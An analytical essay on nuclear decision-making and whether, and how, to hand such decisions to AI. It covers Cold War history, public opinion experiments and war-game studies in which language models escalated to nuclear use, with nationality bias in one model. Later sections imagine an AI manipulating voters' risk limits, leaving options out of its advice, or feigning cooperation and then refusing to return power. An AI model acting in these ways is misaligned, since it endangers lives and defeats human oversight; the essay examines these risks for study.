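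Both governments knew that an arms race would be dangerous, but each wanted the other to bear the risk of the transition. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, and its plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether it was doing so. The commission approved Baruch's plan ten to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

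The veto has since protected nuclear powers and their allies. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, and three months later Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. The Council had unanimously approved earlier rounds of sanctions, but North Korea still carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice did not settle whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has not eliminated any warheads.

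The record is better on the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but in 2026 there were nine. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors probably helped, along with American promises to defend allies and the cost of a bomb programme. The world's stock of warheads has also fallen by more than 80 per cent since the mid-1980s, but mostly because Washington and Moscow chose to cut their own. International bodies have done little to restrain states that already had nuclear weapons.

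### Leaders in a crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles after almost two weeks. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought the chance of nuclear escalation might have been as high as 1 in 100. Kennedy and Bundy had sat in the same meetings and read the same intelligence, but their estimates, which were of slightly different risks, differ by a factor of at least 33.

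The peaceful outcome is weak evidence of which of them judged better. A crisis with a 1 in 3 chance of war would end peacefully 67 per cent of the time, and one with a 1 in 100 chance would do so 99 per cent of the time, so peace was only about one and a half times as likely on Bundy's figure.

If Kennedy's figure was right, the blockade is hard to defend by counting expected deaths. Its expected death toll would have been lower only if leaving the missiles in Cuba carried an even greater chance of an equally bad war. Kennedy feared a worse confrontation later, perhaps over Berlin, but he does not seem to have estimated how likely that was.

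Kennedy did reject his military chiefs' more dangerous plan for air strikes followed by an invasion. The chiefs did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nearly 100 tactical nuclear warheads. About 42,000 Soviet troops were on the island, roughly four times the American estimate. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, learned about the warheads only in 1992.

A second crisis began on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites detected sunlight reflected off clouds and wrongly reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Thirty years later, he said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about 50–50.

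Petrov's decision to overrule a computer is better evidence for having a second judge who does not depend on the first than for keeping humans in control, though people who want human control often cite it. A better computer would not have raised the alarm, and a more obedient officer might have passed it on.

### What voters would approve

Surveys can measure whether voters would accept a nuclear strike. In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to ask Americans about a scenario in which the United States could attack a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory with either nuclear or conventional weapons. They found that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and that people's answers depended largely on which weapon would work better.

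Sagan and Valentino published a starker experiment in 2017, which recreated the choice of August 1945. Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes the design. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60 per cent supported the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 per cent if it would kill two million.

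The smaller strike kills five civilians for every soldier it saves, and the larger one kills 100. Someone who counted every life equally would reject both, while someone who thought one American soldier was worth 50 Iranian civilians would accept only the smaller strike. Few respondents seem to have had a limit between five and 100. One possible reason is that each respondent read only one version, so nobody had to compare the two death tolls. Another is that many supporters of the bomb thought the Iranian people were partly to blame for not having overthrown their government.

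Most respondents also accepted killing civilians with conventional weapons. 67 per cent chose a conventional air attack that would kill 100,000 civilians over the invasion, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017).

None of these versions offered a peaceful alternative. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, reports that when the story also offered a diplomatic settlement, 41.1 per cent chose it and 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) cites Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that a real ground war might kill far fewer American soldiers than the story assumed.

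These findings seem to conflict with a UMass Amherst survey in which 83 per cent of Americans agreed that another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. But a person can support that law in general and still approve of a strike on learning that 20,000 soldiers will otherwise die. Similarly, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945, but only 46 per cent thought in 2015 that it had been right. A president who wanted to launch a strike would present it as a way to save soldiers, so the Iran experiment is probably the better guide to what the public would tolerate in a war.

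None of this measures how well voters judge the risk of escalation, because Iran could not have hit back with a nuclear weapon. Neither could any target in another set of experiments, described in Lawfare, in which between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents in the United States and India supported nuclear use, even when a foreign country carried it out. These surveys are evidence about people's values. An AI that faithfully copied the majority's values in the Iran experiment would carry out the nuclear strike, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants an AI to do what the public wants.

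### Nuclear crises between AI models

In the best-known test of AI models in a nuclear crisis, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, and the rival could not tell that this was unintended.

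At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The table shows how far each model escalated.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are based on small numbers. Each model took part 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so the 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 means two cases. Both resulted from accidents after the model had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

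Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. When a model used nuclear weapons at the tactical level or above, its opponent de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time.

Payne acknowledges that his set-up was artificial. The states were fictional, the games had victory conditions, and in one scenario the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games, so we don't know how often human players would have used the weapons. Payne mentions two studies from 2024 that found earlier models prone to escalation. One of them compared the models with human experts and found the models more aggressive.

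A later experiment suggests that the instructions matter a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even after Red received more tactical weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also described their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a list, so the researchers cannot tell which difference between the two experiments mattered.

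The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of a game. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a named state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

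An answer that appears in fewer than 2 per cent of replies can still occur in many crises if each crisis requires many replies. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn. If each of those 31 or so choices had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. Repetition could explain some of the gap between the two studies, and the pressure to win probably explains much of the rest.

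Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made that pressure as strong as possible. Nine models each chose the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Payne's study and in the benchmark, so its results can be compared across all three.

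| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state on one decision in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state that must win by a fixed turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move when launching always wins | 93–100% of runs |

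The rows differ partly because some count games and others count single answers, and Touchent also set the model to reason only briefly. Still, anyone who saw only the first row would have badly underestimated what the model would do in the other three. The human respondents in the Iran experiment also chose from a short list that someone else had written, so their answers may depend just as heavily on the options they were given.

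Details that should be irrelevant also changed the models' answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up with the prompt in English, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent of runs. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

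Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. In 24 per cent of cases, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. That difference could reflect the two countries' real strategies rather than bias.

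A newer model's behavior in an informal test is harder to excuse. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a scenario in which an enemy is about to kill 1,000 of a country's civilians, and the only way to prevent it is an attack that will kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 0 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French and 27 when they were Iranian, with everything else unchanged. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to attack, but an impartial judge would not decide by nationality. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

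These results concern particular models, most of which now have successors, and a superintelligence might have none of their faults. But the results do show that a model can reason fluently about strategy while its judgement is unstable or biased. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games are useful for exposing such failures but cannot establish that a system is safe. Scale AI, which developed its benchmark with Jensen, similarly warns in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) against reading it as a ranking of which models are fit to advise on nuclear decisions.

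### The argument that human rule is already too dangerous

Arturo Macias argued in an online essay written 77 years after Hiroshima that people should want AI to take over from human politics because human politics is the greater danger. In his view, a financial crash or a hotter climate would not end civilisation by itself, but either could lead to a nuclear war that would. He argues that such a war will happen sooner or later unless the annual risk of nuclear war falls.

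Macias considered two ways out of nuclear danger. The gradual way relies on trade, education and democracy, which make conquest less profitable and connect the elites of different countries. He thought it was working for about 25 years after the Cold War, until Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with personal rule and Vladimir Putin took Russia to war. He concluded that human institutions make too many errors for the nuclear age. The other way is technology, above all an AI that could devise better policies than people can, predict their results and favour no human group. He wanted to build it quickly, and called this a reckless gamble by a civilisation already on the brink.

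The first part of the argument is right if the risk stays constant, since even a 0.5 per cent annual risk adds up to 39 per cent over a century. But not being human doesn't make an AI impartial. Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated American and Iranian civilians very differently. Even an impartial AI could have goals that are bad for everyone.

Macias also argues from the fact that we see no sign of alien civilisations. If AIs often destroyed their makers, he reasons, those AIs would have spread through space and we might have noticed them, whereas a nuclear war would leave nothing for us to notice. But an AI that served its makers well could spread too. The lack of signs suggests at most that few civilisations get as far as building a powerful AI, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous one would be.

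One reader replied that AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear war, and would gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk to gain time for AI safety research. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of nuclear war over that decade is 4.9 per cent. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the delay is worth it when the research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about 5 percentage points. The reader also hoped that new voting methods and prediction markets could make human government more competent, but conceded that they might come too late.

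### A parable about the bomb

*A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about political leaders. A country called Nacirema develops a revolutionary technology and uses it abroad, killing hundreds of thousands of people within days. A rival is certain to copy it. A famous scientist who helped develop the technology proposes that Nacirema demand inspections and destroy the rival if it refuses. The politicians don't adopt this plan or find a better one, and the rival copies the technology in half the time the experts expected.

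Nacirema is "American" spelled backwards, the technology is nuclear fission, and the scientist is John von Neumann. The parable's point is that if leaders failed after such a clear warning, nobody should expect them to handle the next dangerous technology well. This is a little unfair to the leaders, because the Baruch Plan was a serious attempt to get inspections without the threat.

Several readers thought the politicians had been right to reject the ultimatum. One argued that, for as long as nuclear weapons remained a danger, the United States would have had to keep inspectors in every research institution in the world, including its allies', and destroy any country that openly resisted. Someone replied that inspectors would only have needed to watch a few bottlenecks, such as uranium ore and the equipment for enriching it. Another reader expected Stalin to call the bluff, as Saddam Hussein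 later did over inspections in Iraq. The parable's author answered that Saddam had believed the United States needed him against Iran, and that Stalin would have had no such reason to doubt the threat.

They also argued about whether surviving the Cold War vindicates the leaders. The author said that judging them by survival is like judging a lottery ticket by the fact that it won, and that if doing nothing had been fatal, nobody would be here to discuss it. The first critic agreed that survival does not prove the Cold War was safe, but still thought the ultimatum would have been worse.

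A count of expected deaths could favour the ultimatum even if it was certain to start a war. Suppose that a war in 1946, when the United States had only about nine bombs, would have killed 10 million people and prevented any later nuclear war, and that a nuclear war in the 1980s would have killed 300 million. Starting the early war would then mean fewer expected deaths if the chance of the later one was above 3.3 per cent. Many people would still refuse to start it, since their government would be killing 10 million people to avert a war that would probably never have happened. The calculation also depends on the chance that the Cold War would turn nuclear, which nobody knows.

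### How little a quiet record proves

Suppose that every year has the same chance *p* of nuclear use in war, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years in a row without any is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

We set this expression equal to 5 per cent to find the highest *p* that is reasonably compatible with a quiet record. The solution is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95 per cent upper bound, which means that if the true risk were any higher, a record this quiet would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

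Nuclear weapons were not used in war between August 1945 and August 2026, and those 81 years put an upper bound of about 3.7 per cent on the annual risk. If that were the real risk, the chance of nuclear use in the next century would be about 98 per cent. But the record fits an annual risk of 0.01 per cent even better, which would make the chance over a century only 1 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from this record whether people are managing nuclear weapons well or have been lucky.

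Waiting for a longer record would not help much. The experts' median forecast in the Open Nuclear Network's survey works out at roughly 0.25 per cent a year for a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people. The upper bound would fall to that level only after about 1,200 years without such a catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, but it was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1995. The record is also biased, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it. Payne makes a related point about the norm against nuclear use, which may look strong only because every crisis so far has ended before the norm broke. This bias matters less for tactical weapons, because a single strike in 1962 would have left billions of people alive to record it. The absence of such strikes is therefore real evidence about the risk, though it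 covers only 81 years.

### Certifying an AI

By the same rule, we would have to see an AI make about 3,000 independent decisions without an error to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it made one error, the number would rise to about 4,700. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, since an AI with that rate would have a 9.5 per cent chance of getting at least one of 100 such decisions wrong.

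Even if a serious nuclear crisis happened every year, collecting 3,000 of them would take 3,000 years, so the tests would have to be simulations. GPT-5.2's results suggest that behaviour in one simulation is a poor predictor of behaviour in another, let alone in a real war. Testers would also have to decide what counts as an error. Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios no correct answers, partly because even experts can disagree sharply about them. If testers counted every strike as an error, an AI that always refrained would pass, even in cases where refraining would lead to more deaths. If they used a break-even probability, they would build their own risk attitude into the test.

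The decisions must also be independent, which is easy to overlook because a computer can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon. Suppose that testers write 30 scenarios and make 100 small variations of each. If the correlation between the AI's errors on variations of the same scenario is 0.5, the 3,000 answers are worth only about

3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 5 per cent, 50 times the target. Jensen and colleagues allow for this by treating each scenario as one unit, however many answers it produced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in any of their 76 escalation scenarios. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with its doing so in up to about 4 per cent of similar scenarios.

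Copies of an AI create the same problem after testing. Suppose a government uses two systems to check missile warnings, and each accepts 1 per cent of false alarms as real. If their errors are independent, both will accept a given false alarm 1 time in 10,000. If they are copies with the same training and data, they will usually make the same mistakes, so the rate stays close to 1 in 100. A thousand copies would do hardly any better, though their agreement would look convincing. Human experts share errors too, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did about lithium. But they differ in training and experience, and a government can look for an adviser who disagrees. To get the same benefit from AI, it would need systems with different training and separate sources of data, and would have to test whether they fail on different cases.

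## Ways to divide the decision between people and an AI

No one can collect enough evidence to prove that an AI is fit to make every nuclear decision, but some roles require much less proof. An AI that only estimates the chance of escalation does harm only if people act on its estimate, while one that can launch weapons can do harm without anyone's agreement. Governments can give an AI either of these roles or one in between, and each fails in a different way.

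### The AI estimates and people choose

In case 1, the AI might tell the cabinet that the strike has a 1 in 1,500 chance of escalating, explain how it reached that figure and estimate the deaths from each option. Ministers would then question it, consult generals and diplomats, and decide. This arrangement uses the AI to assess the evidence and leaves the choice to people whom voters can remove. It also lets people judge the AI's assessment for themselves, as Petrov did with a computer's missile warning in 1983.

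The arrangement fails if officials approve every recommendation. Psychologists call the habit of trusting a machine too readily automation bias. After an AI has been right for years, an official who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will get the blame. The approval rate doesn't reveal the problem, because a careful official and a lazy one will both approve nearly everything if the AI is right 99 times out of 100.

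A better check is to plant bad recommendations and count how many the officials catch. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. Officials who catch 90 per cent of its errors let through one bad recommendation per 1,000 cases. Officials who catch 10 per cent let through nine, only one fewer than if nobody checked. By the rule of three, testers would need to see officials catch all of 30 planted errors to be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. Officials who suspect a test will be more alert than usual, so testers should also watch for signs that are easier to measure, such as falling review times and meetings in which nobody asks a question.

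Ministers can lose control of the decision even if they check every number, because the AI can leave out options. Suppose it omits the conventional attack that would end the war with 60,000 deaths. At a 1 in 1,500 chance of escalation, the nuclear strike has an expected toll of about 80,000. That is lower than the toll from refraining (100,000) but higher than the toll from the omitted attack, so the AI would have determined the decision without giving a false figure. A cabinet could guard against this by having a separate staff list the options before seeing the AI's list.

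Speed is the usual reason for giving the AI more than an advisory role. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned at a forum in New York in November 2026 that AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and de-escalate. Fausto also accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately. Both effects are plausible. If missiles take 12 minutes to arrive and analysts need eight minutes to assess the threat, leaders have four minutes left. An AI that does the analysis in one minute gives them 11. But if the enemy uses its own AI to plan an attack that leaves only five minutes' warning, leaders again have four minutes, and nobody has time to check the AI's analysis.

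A government that is losing a conventional war usually has days to decide whether to strike, so the argument from speed hardly applies to case 1. The argument is stronger when radar shows incoming missiles, but even then a country with submarines that can survive the attack does not have to respond at once. Soviet planners faced this problem when they designed Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. The system let duty officers in a bunker launch a retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. The planners had considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep the officers.

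### Rules on human control of nuclear weapons

Most official promises about AI and nuclear weapons in effect limit AI to an advisory role. On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a political statement, with no inspections to verify it. It would allow an AI to issue the warning, choose the options and recommend one of them, as long as a person gave the order. France and the United Kingdom have affirmed human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Their wording is broader because it also covers informing the decision, which an AI does when it estimates the chance of escalation.

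The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demanding human control and oversight of the entire command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems never initiate a decision to use the weapons on their own. The dangers it listed included automation bias, false outputs and shorter response times. The resolution does not bind states.

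The votes that day appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Six of the nine states that voted against the nuclear resolution have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China abstained. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) found it unsurprising that no nuclear-weapon state supported the text.

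The United States, France and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution although they had all affirmed the principle at issue, but their votes are poor evidence that any of them wants a machine to decide on a launch. The resolution covers much more than the order to launch, and it describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose either of the other two resolutions, so they probably objected to this text and not to UN discussion of military AI in general. The United States voted against all three. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it objected to global governance of AI when it opposed the general resolution on military AI.

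Diplomats made little further progress in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association, *Emerging Technologies and the NPT*, 2026). In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, restated his country's proposal that humans must always make the decision to use weapons of mass destruction (quoted in Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026). The Assembly had put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session.

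At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. None of the 75 countries has nuclear weapons. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

The US Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for breaking it. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

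A president who approved every one of the AI's recommendations would still be keeping the November 2024 promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule about who gives the order also covers only a small part of the danger of escalation. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point out in a book chapter on military AI that AI systems in, around or directed against nuclear command could all make escalation more likely.

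### People set a number and the AI applies it

A legislature could instead fix the largest acceptable chance of escalation in advance, say 1 in 1,000, and let the AI apply it. In case 1, the AI would clear the strike if it estimated the chance of escalation to be below the limit, and block it otherwise. Legislators can debate the limit in public and in peacetime, before anyone knows which strikes it will permit, and a leader who is losing a war cannot quietly raise it.

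But the drafters of the law also have to define escalation. The table gives illustrative estimates for a single strike under four definitions.

| What counts as escalation | Estimated chance | Verdict under a 1 in 1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear reply by the enemy | 1 in 20 | Blocked |
| A nuclear war that kills at least a million people | 1 in 400 | Blocked |
| A nuclear war that kills at least a million of the country's own citizens | 1 in 1,250 | Cleared |
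| The same, but only counting deaths within 30 days | 1 in 2,000 | Cleared |

Even if the AI is right about all four probabilities, its verdict changes in the third row because the drafters left foreigners out, which is a decision about whose lives count. Voters who approved "1 in 1,000" may never see that decision if it is in a technical annex. Auditors could expose it by rerunning the AI's past verdicts under alternative definitions and publishing how many change.

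A limit on each strike also tempts a government to divide a large operation into small ones. If each of ten strikes has an independent 1 in 1,100 chance of escalating, all ten pass, but the chance that at least one escalates is about 1 in 110. A limit on the total risk in a year would prevent this.

The AI's estimates may drift towards the answer its users want, especially if its developers trained it to help win wars. One sign of this is estimates bunching just below the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, and 40 estimates fall between 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 1,000 but only three fall between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 900, somebody should examine how the AI arrived at them.

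Using the AI's estimate only to block strikes is safer than using it to order them. If people must still approve every strike the AI clears, an estimate that is too low cannot cause a launch unless people also misjudge the case. A wrong veto can also lead to deaths, but in case 1 it would lead to far fewer than a wrongly cleared strike that escalated.

### Can people choose the values while the AI supplies the facts?

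Both of these arrangements rely on people choosing the values and the AI supplying the facts. In 2000 Robin Hanson proposed a similar division for government by betting markets, in which people would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". The idea is attractive because evidence alone cannot settle questions of value, and we cannot find out how Russian command works by voting.

Defining escalation is one case where the division fails, because choosing which facts to estimate already involves values. The facts can also depend on the values people choose. Suppose the enemy knows that the limit is 1 in 1,000, and the AI puts the chance of escalation at 1 in 2,000. The enemy could block the strike by putting its missiles on alert, which would raise the chance to 1 in 500. People therefore need to know how the enemy will respond to a limit before they can choose a sensible one, but the AI cannot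 estimate that response until it knows the limit. The government could keep the limit secret, but then citizens could not check it.

Another difficulty is that most people have no exact values for an AI to look up. They work out an answer when someone asks, and the answer depends on how the question is asked. In the survey experiments about Iran, for example, fewer people chose the nuclear strike when the story also offered a diplomatic settlement. An AI that wrote the questions for a referendum on acceptable risk would influence the result in a similar way.

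An AI could also change what people want without misleading them about any particular fact. For example, it might talk with most citizens every day and mention the deaths caused by excessive caution slightly more often than the deaths caused by war. Over ten years, the limit that the median voter favours might move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The AI would then faithfully apply a limit that voters had formally chosen but that it had influenced them to prefer.

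People who learn more should sometimes change their minds, so a change of mind does not prove manipulation. To help distinguish learning from manipulation, researchers could give randomly chosen panels of citizens the same evidence through different advisers, some AI and some human. If the panels start with similar views and finish with risk limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 20,000, the advisers are influencing them. If all the panels move to about the same new limit, they have probably learned something, although advisers with similar training could share a bias.

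When a decision must be made within minutes, there is no time to consult voters. They have to settle their values beforehand, and the AI has to apply those values to a case nobody foresaw. If the law says nothing about a strike on an unmanned satellite, for example, the AI must set the policy by guessing what people would have wanted.

Part of the division is still worth keeping. Ministers can ask the AI to forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as an enemy mobilisation, and check how often it is right. They can also have it apply the test for obviousness, which would show whether they need to settle their disagreement about values before acting.

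### The AI decides within limits that people can change

People could give the AI more authority by letting it make decisions within limits, while keeping the power to tighten those limits or withdraw the authority. In case 1, a government might let the AI run the war and use up to five tactical weapons against military targets away from cities. The legislature could end this authority at any time. Elected governments already delegate power to generals and central bankers in a similar way. This arrangement lets the AI handle details that nobody foresaw when setting the limits.

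This arrangement is a poor fit for nuclear strikes because the legislature can revoke the authority to launch but cannot recall a missile. If a vote takes two days and a launch takes ten minutes, the legislature can only prevent later launches. The arrangement makes much more sense for supply convoys or electricity grids, where people can usually reverse a mistake.

The power to revoke can also become unusable over time. Suppose that when the AI takes over, 400 officers could run the war without it, and the country needs at least 100 of them to do so. If 15 per cent of those remaining leave each year and are not replaced, only about 93 will be left after nine years. The legislature will still have the legal right to take back control, but doing so would leave the country undefended.

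### Taking power back

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguished two kinds of handover to AI. People hand over decisions when AIs decide for themselves, formally or in practice, and they hand over trust when they rely on AIs not to betray them, though the AIs could. Officials who approve every recommendation an AI makes have handed over decisions, even if they could still switch it off. Ministers may sign every order and still have handed over trust if their country's whole defence network runs on one AI.

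Some people in AI safety who expect a handover of both kinds think it could be temporary. A government might hand over power because it cannot respond quickly enough to an emergency such as a rival's dangerous AI. The AIs in charge would pursue modest aims cautiously, and might slow technological change because they too would fear losing control of it. They would need to understand human values only well enough to get through the emergency, not well enough to shape the entire future, and they would keep asking people about those values. Afterwards they might return the decisions to people. If this is reasonably likely, people should keep their parliaments, ministries and courts in the meantime.

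One unusual reason to return power to people is that they may be harder to exploit. An enemy who stole a copy of a governing AI could run it thousands of times to learn how much provocation it would tolerate before ordering a strike, but could not test a president this way.

The main objection is that institutions can formally remain in place after their staff have lost the ability to do the work. Reviewing an AI's proposals is different from devising a plan, making the decision under pressure and carrying it out. People judge difficult work well partly because they have done similar work themselves. The AI will also tend to take over the hardest decisions early, which are the ones that build judgement. Reviewers may still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the job, and paying people to practise looks more wasteful as the AI performs better.

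A government could preserve people's ability to work without the AI through regular exercises. For one unannounced week a year, people could run a department themselves, and the AI would step in only to prevent a disaster. If people make ten times as many mistakes as the AI, this would raise the department's yearly total by about 17 per cent. For nuclear decisions, the exercises would have to be simulations. Warning signs would include people needing more time to take over, the AI stepping in more often, and managers who have never done the job alone. A government that keeps postponing the exercise because it would be too dangerous has probably already lost the ability to run the department without the AI.

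Once people have entrusted power to an AI, taking it back depends on the AI's cooperation, however competent the people are. Practicing the return of power offers limited reassurance, because an AI that planned to refuse later could cooperate in every exercise.

### The AI decides everything

In the arrangement that gives the AI the most power, nobody can overrule it. It decides how much risk is acceptable and whether to strike in case 1, as in the form of AI rule that Scott Alexander calls "God". The best argument for this arrangement is that case 1 might never arise, because the AI could make every country disarm, or could stop a war before either side was close to defeat.

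If the AI's values were bad, however, people would have to learn this from news, statistics and courts under its control. They might notice that independent auditors had lost access, or that the AI had stopped publishing forecasts that anyone could check. They could not act on these signs, so they would have to do all their testing before the handover.

It might be even harder to tell if an AI was far too cautious, because people can't count the medicines that nobody was allowed to develop the way they can count accidents. A century without a disaster could mean that the AI had chosen its limits well, or that it had forbidden many things people would have thought worth the risk.

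### Government in "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gradually shifts control from people towards AI. The project recommends the scenario but does not predict it. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, describe a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the whole process reversible.

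Human governments still set the limits during that decade. They negotiate severe restrictions on AI progress and robot production, and accept slower growth. Even so, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s in the plan's economic model. A "Citizen's Dividend" distributes the gains, so the average person's real wealth rises by about the same factor.

The arrangement changes once superintelligence exists. The scenario's epilogue sketches concrete solutions to some of that period's problems, but one of its authors says that in practice people should mostly be handing over to the AIs by then. The author thinks the AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems, but accepts that making them so competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The author also wishes the team had thought about this more carefully.

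If several attitudes to risk are defensible, somebody would still have to choose among them, even with a philosophically competent AI. People could make that choice themselves and leave almost everything else to the AI, but they would need to be able to understand the options.

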